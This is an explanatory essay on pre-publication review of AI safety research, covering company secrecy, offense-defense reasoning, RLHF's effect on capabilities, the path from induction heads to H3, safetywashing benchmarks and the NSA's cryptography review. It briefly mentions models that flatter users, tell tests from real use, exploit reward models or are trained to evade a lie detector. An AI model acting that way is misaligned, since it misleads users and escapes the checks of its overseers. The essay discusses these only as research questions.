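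Secrecy usually doesn't stop the company itself from using a capability insight, which makes its motive more important. DeepMind can put a better training method into the next Gemini while keeping the paper from competitors, and Anthropic has gone on to release models that it described as advancing the frontier. Withholding the paper slows everyone else and may reduce the number of groups able to build dangerous systems. It also widens the leading company's advantage and leaves outside safety researchers to study models whose training they don't understand.

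### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can catch a company that breaks a public promise more easily than one that misuses a private procedure. In 2024 Google and other companies promised at an international summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that sets out how developers built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. The lawmakers could complain because they knew what Google had promised and could see that the model card was missing.

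Nobody can make a similar complaint about a paper they don't know exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers how the company publishes and redacts its risk reports and has them externally reviewed. Those reports are about the dangers of its models and safeguards, so reviewing them doesn't show how many alignment papers the company has held back, or why.

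Nearly everything known about DeepMind's rules came from staff accounts. The legal limits on what its London staff may say come from a promise not to disparage the company, which many had to sign to get the job. Wilkins reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause in 2026, and that one thought it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

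### What a public body could copy

A public review body could adopt much of Conjecture's paperwork. Its opening questions cover who already knows a finding and in what form, which reviewers need to know to judge the finding's likely effects. Reviewing projects at the start would warn researchers as early as a list of banned topics would. The private label is a simple form of tiered disclosure, meaning release in stages or to limited audiences, and would let other safety groups examine a sensitive method. The public body could also improve on company practice by requiring reviewers to record whether they restricted a paper for safety, commercial or other reasons, and by letting an independent auditor read a sample of the restricted papers.

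A government would find the default of secrecy much harder to copy. Conjecture can make its coordinator justify any refusal to keep something secret because its staff agreed to work on those terms, but an American government body would face the courts' presumption against stopping a publication. Conjecture also relies on personal trust, spoken rather than written communication, and the threat of dismissal, whereas a public body needs to give written reasons that an author can appeal. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers can take a job elsewhere, as Carlini did, but a researcher under a national rule would have to leave the country.

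Another difficulty is how much of the criteria to disclose. Olah refused to describe what Anthropic considers safe to publish. A company can keep its criteria private, but researchers can't obey a public rule they aren't allowed to read. Publishing detailed criteria with examples would help honest authors, but it would also show developers which findings the body's experts consider most valuable. Vague criteria would avoid that, but two reviewers could easily treat the same paper differently.

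The body would also know less than the companies. DeepMind's reviewers can check DeepMind's own code to see whether a university's finding is new to its engineers. A public reviewer would have to ask the company. But a company that already used the method in secret would have good commercial reasons to call the paper dangerous, because publication would let its competitors use the method too.

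## The view that publication should stay open

People who want AI research to stay open argue that secrecy hinders people trying to prevent harm more than people trying to cause it. Several made this case in 2019, after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released its code so others could study the threat and learn to detect it. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but thought the danger made openness more important, because researchers need access to a tool to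 find its misuses and guard against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced these arguments to computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes, because hackers might find the flaw anyway and users can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same reasoning would always work for AI, so they set out what it depends on.

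### Who gains more from a paper

They compare how much a paper helps attackers, who would misuse it, with how much it helps defenders. A paper adds little danger if attackers already have the finding, would soon work it out, or lack the money or skill to use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a finding but not to discover it. A paper's new ideas most help strong groups that had just missed them, while its code helps weaker groups and its trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training.

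Defenders must also be able to act on what they learn. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. But the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is generally harder to defend against than software flaws. For example, criminals have used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognize each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

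They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, so their framework supports openness for some results and not others. The framework covers only security, and the benefits of openness for scientific progress and for the public's ability to see what AI companies are doing could still outweigh a security cost. But they reject the sceptics' argument that someone else would release the same work anyway. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

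### An interpretability result and an evaluation result

Suppose interpretability researchers publish the internal pattern that signals a model's false statements, along with a detector for it. A fraudster who runs his own chatbot gains almost nothing, since he can leave the detector out. A developer who wants to sell a model that misleads its users undetected is more worrying, because he could train the model to evade the published detector. The Grover paper reports a version of this problem. After a detector screened out the fake articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

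Defenders probably gain more. A company that runs a model can add the detector on its own servers without asking users to do anything. Outside researchers can check whether the pattern appears in other models, and may find that it doesn't. On balance, the framework favours publishing the method, though a company might withhold the exact detector it uses.

One example of an evaluation result is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Clark argues from the trend that AI systems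 are becoming able to do AI research, because much of a researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

Criminals learn almost nothing from these numbers that they couldn't learn by trying the models. Officials learn more, since few of them can judge the trend from their own experience. It is less clear that they can act on it, because there is no patch for the automation of AI research, and the benefit depends on how governments and companies respond. But the risk of misuse is so small that even a modest benefit justifies publication.

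### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

A striking evaluation result could still do harm by attracting more investment to AI. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, accepts this and favours publication anyway. He had supported the creation of ARC Evals, which later became METR, and wrote the essay at its request, but spoke only for himself. He was thinking mainly of agents, in which software lets a language model take a series of steps toward a goal. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and impressions of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design when these couldn't easily be separated from the results. ARC Evals was more cautious, and left transcripts and details of the agents out of its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude.

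Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. How carefully a company protects a model from theft depends partly on what it thinks a thief could do with it. Even a careful company may wrongly believe its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react to what AI can do, and Christiano thinks clear evidence affects policy more than it affects the speed of research. The people pushing hardest for progress already know what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that sharing such information does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm.

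He also argued that faster progress on agents might be less harmful than it seems. If companies neglected agents while spending billions on larger models, easy improvements would accumulate, and developers would make them all quickly once funding arrived. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. Since he valued a day of technical safety work on very powerful systems at about twice a day in 2023, the loss and the gain would roughly cancel out. This depends heavily on his guess of half a day, for which he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. For the two to cancel out, a later day would have to be worth only 1.1 times a present one at 0.9, but ten times as much at 0.1.

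This second argument is weaker now. Clark describes an explosion of coding tools that use agents, so developers no longer neglect agents, and Christiano himself expected less slowing later in areas that already attract heavy investment. His main argument doesn't depend on the second, but it does require evaluators who are free to publish. According to Reuters, AI companies and evaluators have discussed letting company employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder for one person to compare companies.

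### What secrecy does to safety researchers

Secrecy may also make safety researchers worse at their work. Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, writes in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that he first accepted the case for keeping dangerous ideas secret but turned against it after seeing the results.

People who believe they have a dangerous idea keep it from critics who could tell them it is wrong or already known. They rarely test it or search the literature, because they don't intend to use it. Beren says he often heard about "super infohazardous" ideas, and when someone explained them to him, they turned out to be methods that had been public for years with mixed results. Researchers seldom publish failures, so several doctoral students may have already tried and dropped an idea that looks new. Holding a dangerous secret brings status, and nobody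 can show that the secret is worthless. A manager can also cite secret dangers to avoid explaining a decision.

One remedy is to let a small group of trusted people read everything. Beren expects such a group to have too much to read, and doubts that the people who are prominent when a field is young will produce most of its later ideas. He argues that if new advances had been shared only with the machine-learning experts of 2012, most of the people who have since improved the field could never have entered it.

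His evidence is personal, but he isn't alone. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes junior effective altruists working on biological risks who defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. Conjecture concedes in its own policy that sharing makes people better at alignment research: "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food."

Beren would still restrict a finding if there were strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than the median NeurIPS paper does, works on real systems at scale, is new to the field and has no implications for safety.

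Beren's test would restrict an idea only if it works at scale. An early version of a completely different approach to AI would probably perform worse than existing systems, so the test would allow its publication even if the approach later proved decisive. A critic in the discussion of *the problem with infohazards as a concept* argues that a few compact ideas dominate scientific progress, as in quantum mechanics and information theory. If so, one leak could matter enormously. But a few compact ideas might matter just as much in alignment, and secrecy would keep them from most of the people able to develop them.

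### What AI researchers have said about review

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. The survey was sent to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) responded. Of these, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review". The questionnaire defined this as a norm or policy of holding serious discussions about the ethics of publishing, so the 59% in favour weren't endorsing a power to block papers.

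Of the researchers surveyed, 84% also said that people must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits these preferences fairly well, because it described the model while holding back the largest version. A rule against publishing capability insights would conflict with them, because it would withhold the method. The choice of reviewer would also matter. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73, while respondents overall rated their trust in scientific associations above 2.

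No later survey appears to have repeated the question about review. Rao (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, studied openness in how conferences referee papers, which is a different issue. Newer evidence on researchers' fears is mixed. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and found that only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their greatest worry. But when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers a year later, 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those 25 were not a random sample, since Field and colleagues had invited 182 people and chosen many of them because they had published on related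 subjects.

The 25 interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Field and colleagues report that almost all favoured some form of transparency, but that only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. One interviewee thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the underlying danger. Precise criteria for papers would have the same problem.

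### When the feared harm is faster progress

Supporters of restriction can accept all of Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of misuse and still object that it doesn't settle the cases they care about most. The framework deals with people who deliberately use a technology to cause harm. It sets aside the wider effects of a technology's spread, and only an appendix suggests how to extend the analysis to careless users.

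The appendix to the invented paper on clear reasoning described a trick that cut training compute to a third. If faster progress is itself dangerous, every developer who adopts the trick adds to the danger, even without meaning any harm. Most developers could use it immediately, and defenders would have no fix to distribute. Safety researchers would get cheaper experiments, but so would the much larger number of people working on capabilities. On these assumptions, the framework favours withholding the appendix.

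Many AI researchers would probably reject the assumption that faster progress is dangerous. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. This doesn't refute the supporters of restriction, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

For those who do fear faster progress, the open view fails as a general rule but still supports publishing much safety research. Christiano already counted acceleration as a harm, so the objection leaves his case for publishing evaluation results largely intact. Publishing the detector for false statements also looks safe if it doesn't help anyone train a more capable model. But neither Christiano nor Beren argues for publishing a method proven to greatly reduce training compute.

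Defenders of openness also differ over extreme cases. Socher wanted full and immediate publication of a model whose dangers he acknowledged, and the computer scientist George Davida opposed even voluntary government review of cryptography papers. Beren says people should generally keep quiet about a completely new technique that speeds up training 100-fold. His four conditions for secrecy could also cover the threefold saving in the invented appendix, if it worked at scale. His conditions and his exception for huge gains conflict when a new alignment method happens to make training 100 times faster. The method wouldn't meet the conditions because it helps safety, but it would be kept secret under the exception.

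## Whether safety findings can be separated from capability gains

How much safety research a ban on capability insights would block depends on how often safety papers contain such insights. Reviewing papers by subject works only if safety subjects produce few capability insights, while reviewing them by effects can tolerate more overlap, provided reviewers can see it in the manuscript. The best-documented cases of overlap come from alignment and interpretability work between 2017 and 2023. That work is old by the standards of AI, but some of its consequences are now visible.

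### Training a model on human preferences

The usual example of alignment work that made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model fresh from its main training only continues text. Asked a question, it may reply with five more questions, because many web pages go on that way. RLHF changes which continuations it favours:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
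2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
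4. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts far from its starting point. Without one, it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

The reward model makes the method affordable, because it can grade far more answers than people could.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their expected consequences and train it toward the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to dismissed training on expensive human judgements as impractical, so they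 took no interest in these problems. He wanted a working version that would get people started on solving them.

In mid-2017 Christiano tried the method on an older LSTM language model, but the result didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under his colleague Geoffrey Irving finished the first project with language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

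### What RLHF cost

Christiano still thinks the work on RLHF was worth doing. More ambitious alignment proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. Researchers can also learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it. He makes a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

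In the discussion of Christiano's post, a critic named Oliver estimates that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver likens ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He says RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020, and credits it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. By his figures, RLHF alone would have brought advanced AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

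Christiano and Oliver disagree mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations and had nearly the same success. He attributes most of the excitement to a free, easy-to-use chat window that showed the public how good language models had already become. He cites comparisons of two OpenAI models, one tuned mostly by imitation and the next by RLHF, which showed real but modest differences. Oliver answers that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over the kind of offensive or controversial replies that had ruined earlier chatbots. A later reply cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile conversations in early 2023 and was apparently trained without RLHF. This is suggestive, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

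Christiano and Oliver also disagree about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano says the researcher whose team built ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Oliver replies that this researcher had safety motives too, and that no capability-focused company outside this circle had set up its own RLHF programme.

These figures are all estimates, and the gap between a few days and two months comes mostly from different assumptions about replacements. The two men agree on more than the figures suggest. Christiano accepts that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and that further work on it will too, but he denies that it adds much to the capabilities that make AI dangerous. A reviewer might have approved RLHF if they looked only for savings in training compute, but stopped it if they counted the investment that a popular product attracts.

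### From induction heads to H3

Interpretability work looks safer to publish because it usually leaves the model unchanged. The main case against this view began with Anthropic's March 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain why a language model predicts text better as it reads more of a document. They hoped that understanding such mechanisms would help people anticipate dangerous behaviour in later models.

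A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads are components that retrieve information from earlier tokens. Olsson and colleagues studied a pair of heads that work together. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Okafor" on its first page, and the model has just reached "Ada" again. The first head has already marked "Okafor" as a token that came after "Ada". The second head, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction. This works even for names that weren't in the training data, because the head copies a pattern from the text being processed.

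Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off induction heads greatly reduced how much the model benefited from a longer text. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the model suddenly got better at using context. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence for small models causal, but for large models they had mostly correlations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses induction heads as a case study in interpretability for safety, and notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

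Attention compares every token with all the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and its computation grows almost in proportion to length. In 2022 such models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why, using two tiny tests that it connected to the work of Olsson and colleagues. In the induction-head test, a special symbol appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

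Two-layer attention models scored 100% on both tests. An existing state-space design called S4D managed 35.6% and 86.0%, and another, Gated State Spaces, managed 6.8% and 78.0%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart. They built a new layer, H3, to do both:

Output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying them number by number. The inner part, SSM_shift, keeps the last few tokens, so the first multiplication can pass "2" on because "a" came just before it. SSM_diag then stores the "2" for the rest of the text, and the final multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8%.

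The improvement carried over to real text. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Among models with about 125 million weights, a transformer reached 20.6, H3 reached 21.0, and Gated State Spaces, the better of the two earlier designs, reached 24.0. H3 closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer, and a larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

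### How much of H3 came from interpretability

Fu and colleagues say their tests drew on research into how transformers learn from context, citing Olsson and colleagues. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the episode, quotes a further acknowledgement from Fu and colleagues' appendix. It also quotes the developers of Hyena, a design that builds on H3, who say in their paper that their work "would not have been possible" without research including the induction-heads paper. So the capability researchers themselves credit this research with influencing their work.

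It is hard to say how much the influence mattered. Associative recall comes from a 2016 paper, so Fu and colleagues could have found one of their two tests without any safety research. They also built a hybrid from Gated State Spaces, the design that failed both tests, by adding two attention layers. It reached 19.8, only 0.2 behind the H3 hybrid. The tests seem to have mattered a good deal for a model without attention but very little for the hybrid. Part of H3's speed came from running the calculations more efficiently on existing chips, which had nothing to do with induction heads.

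According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the language gap between state-space layers and attention. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built on H3's design and again used an induction-heads test to explain what earlier models lacked. Their other running example adapted a copying task that was already several years old. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers.

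*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that such designs would probably not become the state of the art. One reply added that no capability advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to a leading model. This is less reassuring now, because Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found growing use of hybrids that mix different kinds of layer. Their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, covered 59 model releases up to September 2026. They also found that the strongest open models still rely on retrieving individual tokens, as attention does, and they decline to credit any model's quality to its attention design. Interpretability helped start a line of research that resembles part of today's practice, but this evidence doesn't show how much slower that practice would have developed without the 2022 paper.

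### When a test becomes a target

Evaluators often write a program to grade their tests, because people are too slow and expensive to check thousands of attempts. Developers can use the same program to train a model, by letting it attempt each task many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass. This is RLHF with the grader in place of the reward model, and developers train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems in much the same way. They can also use a test indirectly, by trying several designs and keeping the one that scores best.

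H3 is a documented case of the indirect use. Olsson and colleagues had identified induction heads by showing models a random sequence twice and observing the heads' behavior. Fu and colleagues used a related task with a vocabulary of 20 symbols, which could be used to score any design, and then built the H3 layer to pass it. A year later, Gu and Dao used a similar test to help diagnose a remaining weakness. Earlier state-space models updated their running summary by the same rule for every token, so they couldn't keep or discard information depending on the token. Gu and Dao's model, Mamba, makes the rule depend on the token, and it solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens.

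The test in this case came from interpretability research and measured a useful skill. Developers could train on evaluations of dangerous behaviour in the same way, though this case doesn't prove that they have. Suppose an evaluator assembles hundreds of automatically graded research tasks to find out whether a model can do AI research. The published score would help developers little, but they could train models on the tasks using the grader.

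Evaluators can't rely on instructions about a benchmark's proper use to prevent capability gains from being reported as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes BBQ, a test for social bias. Some of its questions have answers stated in the text, and BBQ includes these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Google DeepMind nonetheless reported results on the comparison questions as a safety measure. The paper also found that researchers studying distorted images at first used measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later drifted to measures that didn't.

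### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues examined how many safety tests measure anything other than general ability. If a test measures only general ability, a company could train a larger model, get a higher score and announce progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Model i's score is (B · PC₁)_i, where B is the table of rescaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

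For each safety test, Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely the ranking of models on safety matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. They scored every safety test so that higher means safer, and called any correlation under 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

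| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
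| Human jailbreaks | Resists human-written tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. But some problems got worse as models improved. More capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

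### What the correlations leave out

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability doesn't show that research on the benchmark's subject would make AI more capable. Ren and colleagues compared models that differ in size, data and training. Larger training runs raise scores on both safety and capability tests, so the two rise together. But safety researchers usually change one thing about one model. Suppose a team trains a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise repeat a myth, and its mathematics and science results stay the same. This raises its score on TruthfulQA, which has an 81.2% correlation with capability, but nobody has learned how to build a more capable system.

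The Brier score measures calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but it also improves when the model is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier score and accuracy across chat models. The score may still isolate gains in calibration quite well when researchers compare two methods on a single model.

A low correlation between a safety test and capability doesn't guarantee that a paper on the same subject contains no capability gains. A test of how clearly a model reasons might not correlate with capability at all, but the hypothetical paper on that subject would still have its compute saving in the appendix. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established tests. They studied models from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

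*Safetywashing* is good evidence that the label "safety" on a test means little, but it didn't measure the effects of individual papers, so it is weak evidence about how many safety papers contain capability insights.

### Supervising what people cannot check

Ren and colleagues come closer to making a claim about research itself when they discuss scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check. If a model writes a 50,000-line program, a human reviewer might miss a hidden flaw, so researchers might train another model to point out suspicious passages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on people recognizing the better answer, and scalable oversight is meant to keep it working when they no longer can.

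Better supervision can also produce a more capable model. Once a model's answers are better than most people's, developers who rely on human judgements run short of useful corrections, which better supervision would supply. Ren and colleagues report this argument and add that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving general performance. They say researchers increasingly use the term "oversight" for giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning to improve its mathematics results.

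Their numerical evidence for this is limited. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers use in oversight experiments, correlate strongly with capability when a model answers the questions alone. An oversight experiment instead tests whether a person can get the truth from a model that knows more than they do. A method could improve the person's judgement without changing the model.

The argument still holds for methods that feed the better judgements back into training. Christiano, who supports this work, is excited about training AI to give "more correct answers" where human overseers can't easily judge the results. Such a model is both easier to trust and more capable, and rewording the paper could not separate the two. But a reviewer could treat a study of whether people catch more errors with an AI assistant as an evaluation, provided that nobody used the results to train the model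 being checked.

### Work that falls mostly on one side

Some safety methods, such as "unlearning", add little to capability because they remove something from the model. In unlearning, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Ren and colleagues use the WMDP test for this kind of work. They also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Defences against jailbreaks don't teach a model to solve harder problems, though they give companies more confidence to sell it, as RLHF did.

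Interpretability has similar examples, such as activation addition, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait and add it while the model runs to steer its behaviour. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called this the only new alignment method he knew of to come from interpretability. Another participant added a closely related technique that grew out of research on a small model that plays the board game Othello. The first participant argued that research on a model's values will mostly help alignment, while research that tries to explain transformers in general will mostly help capabilities, partly because more people work on capabilities. Someone else objected that broad research is more likely to solve problems nobody yet knows about. A reviewer could apply the distinction to a manuscript fairly easily,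 but it would count against the work that many interpretability researchers consider most important.

Capability research has helped safety too. Christiano's 2017 experiment used an older kind of model and disappointed him, while Irving's team succeeded in 2019, when OpenAI was building GPT-2, a transformer. Christiano had expected methods based on debate to start working on a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the size needed was off by a factor of about 100. These alignment experiments probably needed better models. A strict ban on capability insights in 2017 would have covered the transformer, and might have delayed RLHF on language models more than a ban on RLHF itself. But more capable models also know more about weapons, so capability research isn't necessarily good for safety overall.

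### What a reviewer could have seen beforehand

In 2017 a reviewer could have predicted that RLHF would make more people want to use a model, since it trains the model to give answers people prefer. The size of the effect was much harder to predict, because most of the specialists a reviewer might have consulted thought the approach impractical. Oliver says he warned that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use, but he dates those warnings to the two years before the exchange, around 2021 and 2022, when OpenAI had already published its first results.

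The induction-heads paper gave a reviewer less evidence to judge by, because it contained no new way to train or design a model. But it argued that one mechanism might explain most of a model's ability to learn from context, which was a hint for anyone building a rival to the transformer. Fu and colleagues used this hint nine months later. Almost any good explanation of why a model works offers a similar hint, so a reviewer who restricted papers on that ground would have stopped a large part of interpretability research.

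A review body might try to avoid such guesses by asking authors for capability scores on the same model before and after applying their method. The comparison would reveal the compute saving in the invented appendix if authors also had to report their compute use. It would not have revealed most of the effect of RLHF, which raised ordinary test results only modestly while making the model fit for public use. Nor would it have revealed H3, because Olsson and colleagues didn't improve any model.

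Sorting papers by narrow subject wouldn't solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues found that scores on an older test of resistance to misleading questions had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively. People had defended both as safety research with much the same arguments. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor way to predict which safety tests correlate with capability. Predicting how a whole paper will affect capability is probably harder.

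Safety findings and capability gains overlap most clearly when alignment researchers change how a model learns, as in RLHF and much of scalable oversight. Reviewers can usually see this overlap but not how large it is. Interpretability research had a real but indirect influence on H3 and its successors, though the original interpretability manuscript showed little sign of it. For evaluations, the risk lies mainly in tasks and graders that developers could train on, and authors can often leave those out and still report what they found.

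## What the NSA's review of cryptography papers showed

Cryptography, the design of ciphers that keep messages secret, is the closest precedent for reviewing papers whose protective and harmful uses overlap. From the late 1970s the NSA tried to limit what American academics published about it, first through patents and grants and then through a voluntary review of papers. In late 2026 the agency asked AI companies to stop some of their cryptography research.

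### Why the agency feared two kinds of paper

The NSA reads foreign governments' secret messages and protects those of the United States, and academic papers could make both jobs harder. Foreign governments could adopt a strong published cipher, which would leave the agency unable to read their messages. Papers on cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, could also reveal flaws. If the NSA was already exploiting the flaw, the country using that cipher would switch to another. If the flaw was in an American cipher, foreign code-breakers could exploit it. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, traces these fears to a 1979 speech by Admiral Bobby Inman, then the agency's director.

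The harm from publishing a cryptography paper could last for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that the NSA was designing equipment to stay in use through 2030, and that some machines still in service dated from shortly after the Second World War. Delaying a paper for six months would have done little to protect these machines. But Wallerstein also saw a danger in secrecy, because banks and other businesses were starting to depend on computers that foreign agents might tamper with, and good public ciphers would help protect those computers.

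### How a design rule gives away an attack

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows why a review rule that passes papers on design and stops papers on attack, or the reverse, doesn't work. The US National Bureau of Standards proposed DES in 1975 to protect unclassified government data, and recommended it to businesses. IBM had developed the cipher, and the NSA suggested changes.

DES scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes in part of a secret key and then uses eight fixed tables to replace groups of six bits with groups of four. An attack called differential cryptanalysis exploits unevenness in the tables:

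1. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, X and X′, that differ in chosen bits. The difference is X ⊕ X′, where ⊕ compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they disagree.
2. Mixing in a key K leaves the difference unchanged, because (X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X′ ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X′. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key.
3. The tables do change the difference, but some changes are likelier than others. A perfectly even table would give each of the 16 possible output differences a probability of 1/16.
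4. The attacker links likely changes into a chain that runs through most of the rounds. The probability of the whole chain is roughly the product of the probabilities of its steps.
5. Pairs that follow the chain give away bits of the key used in the last round.

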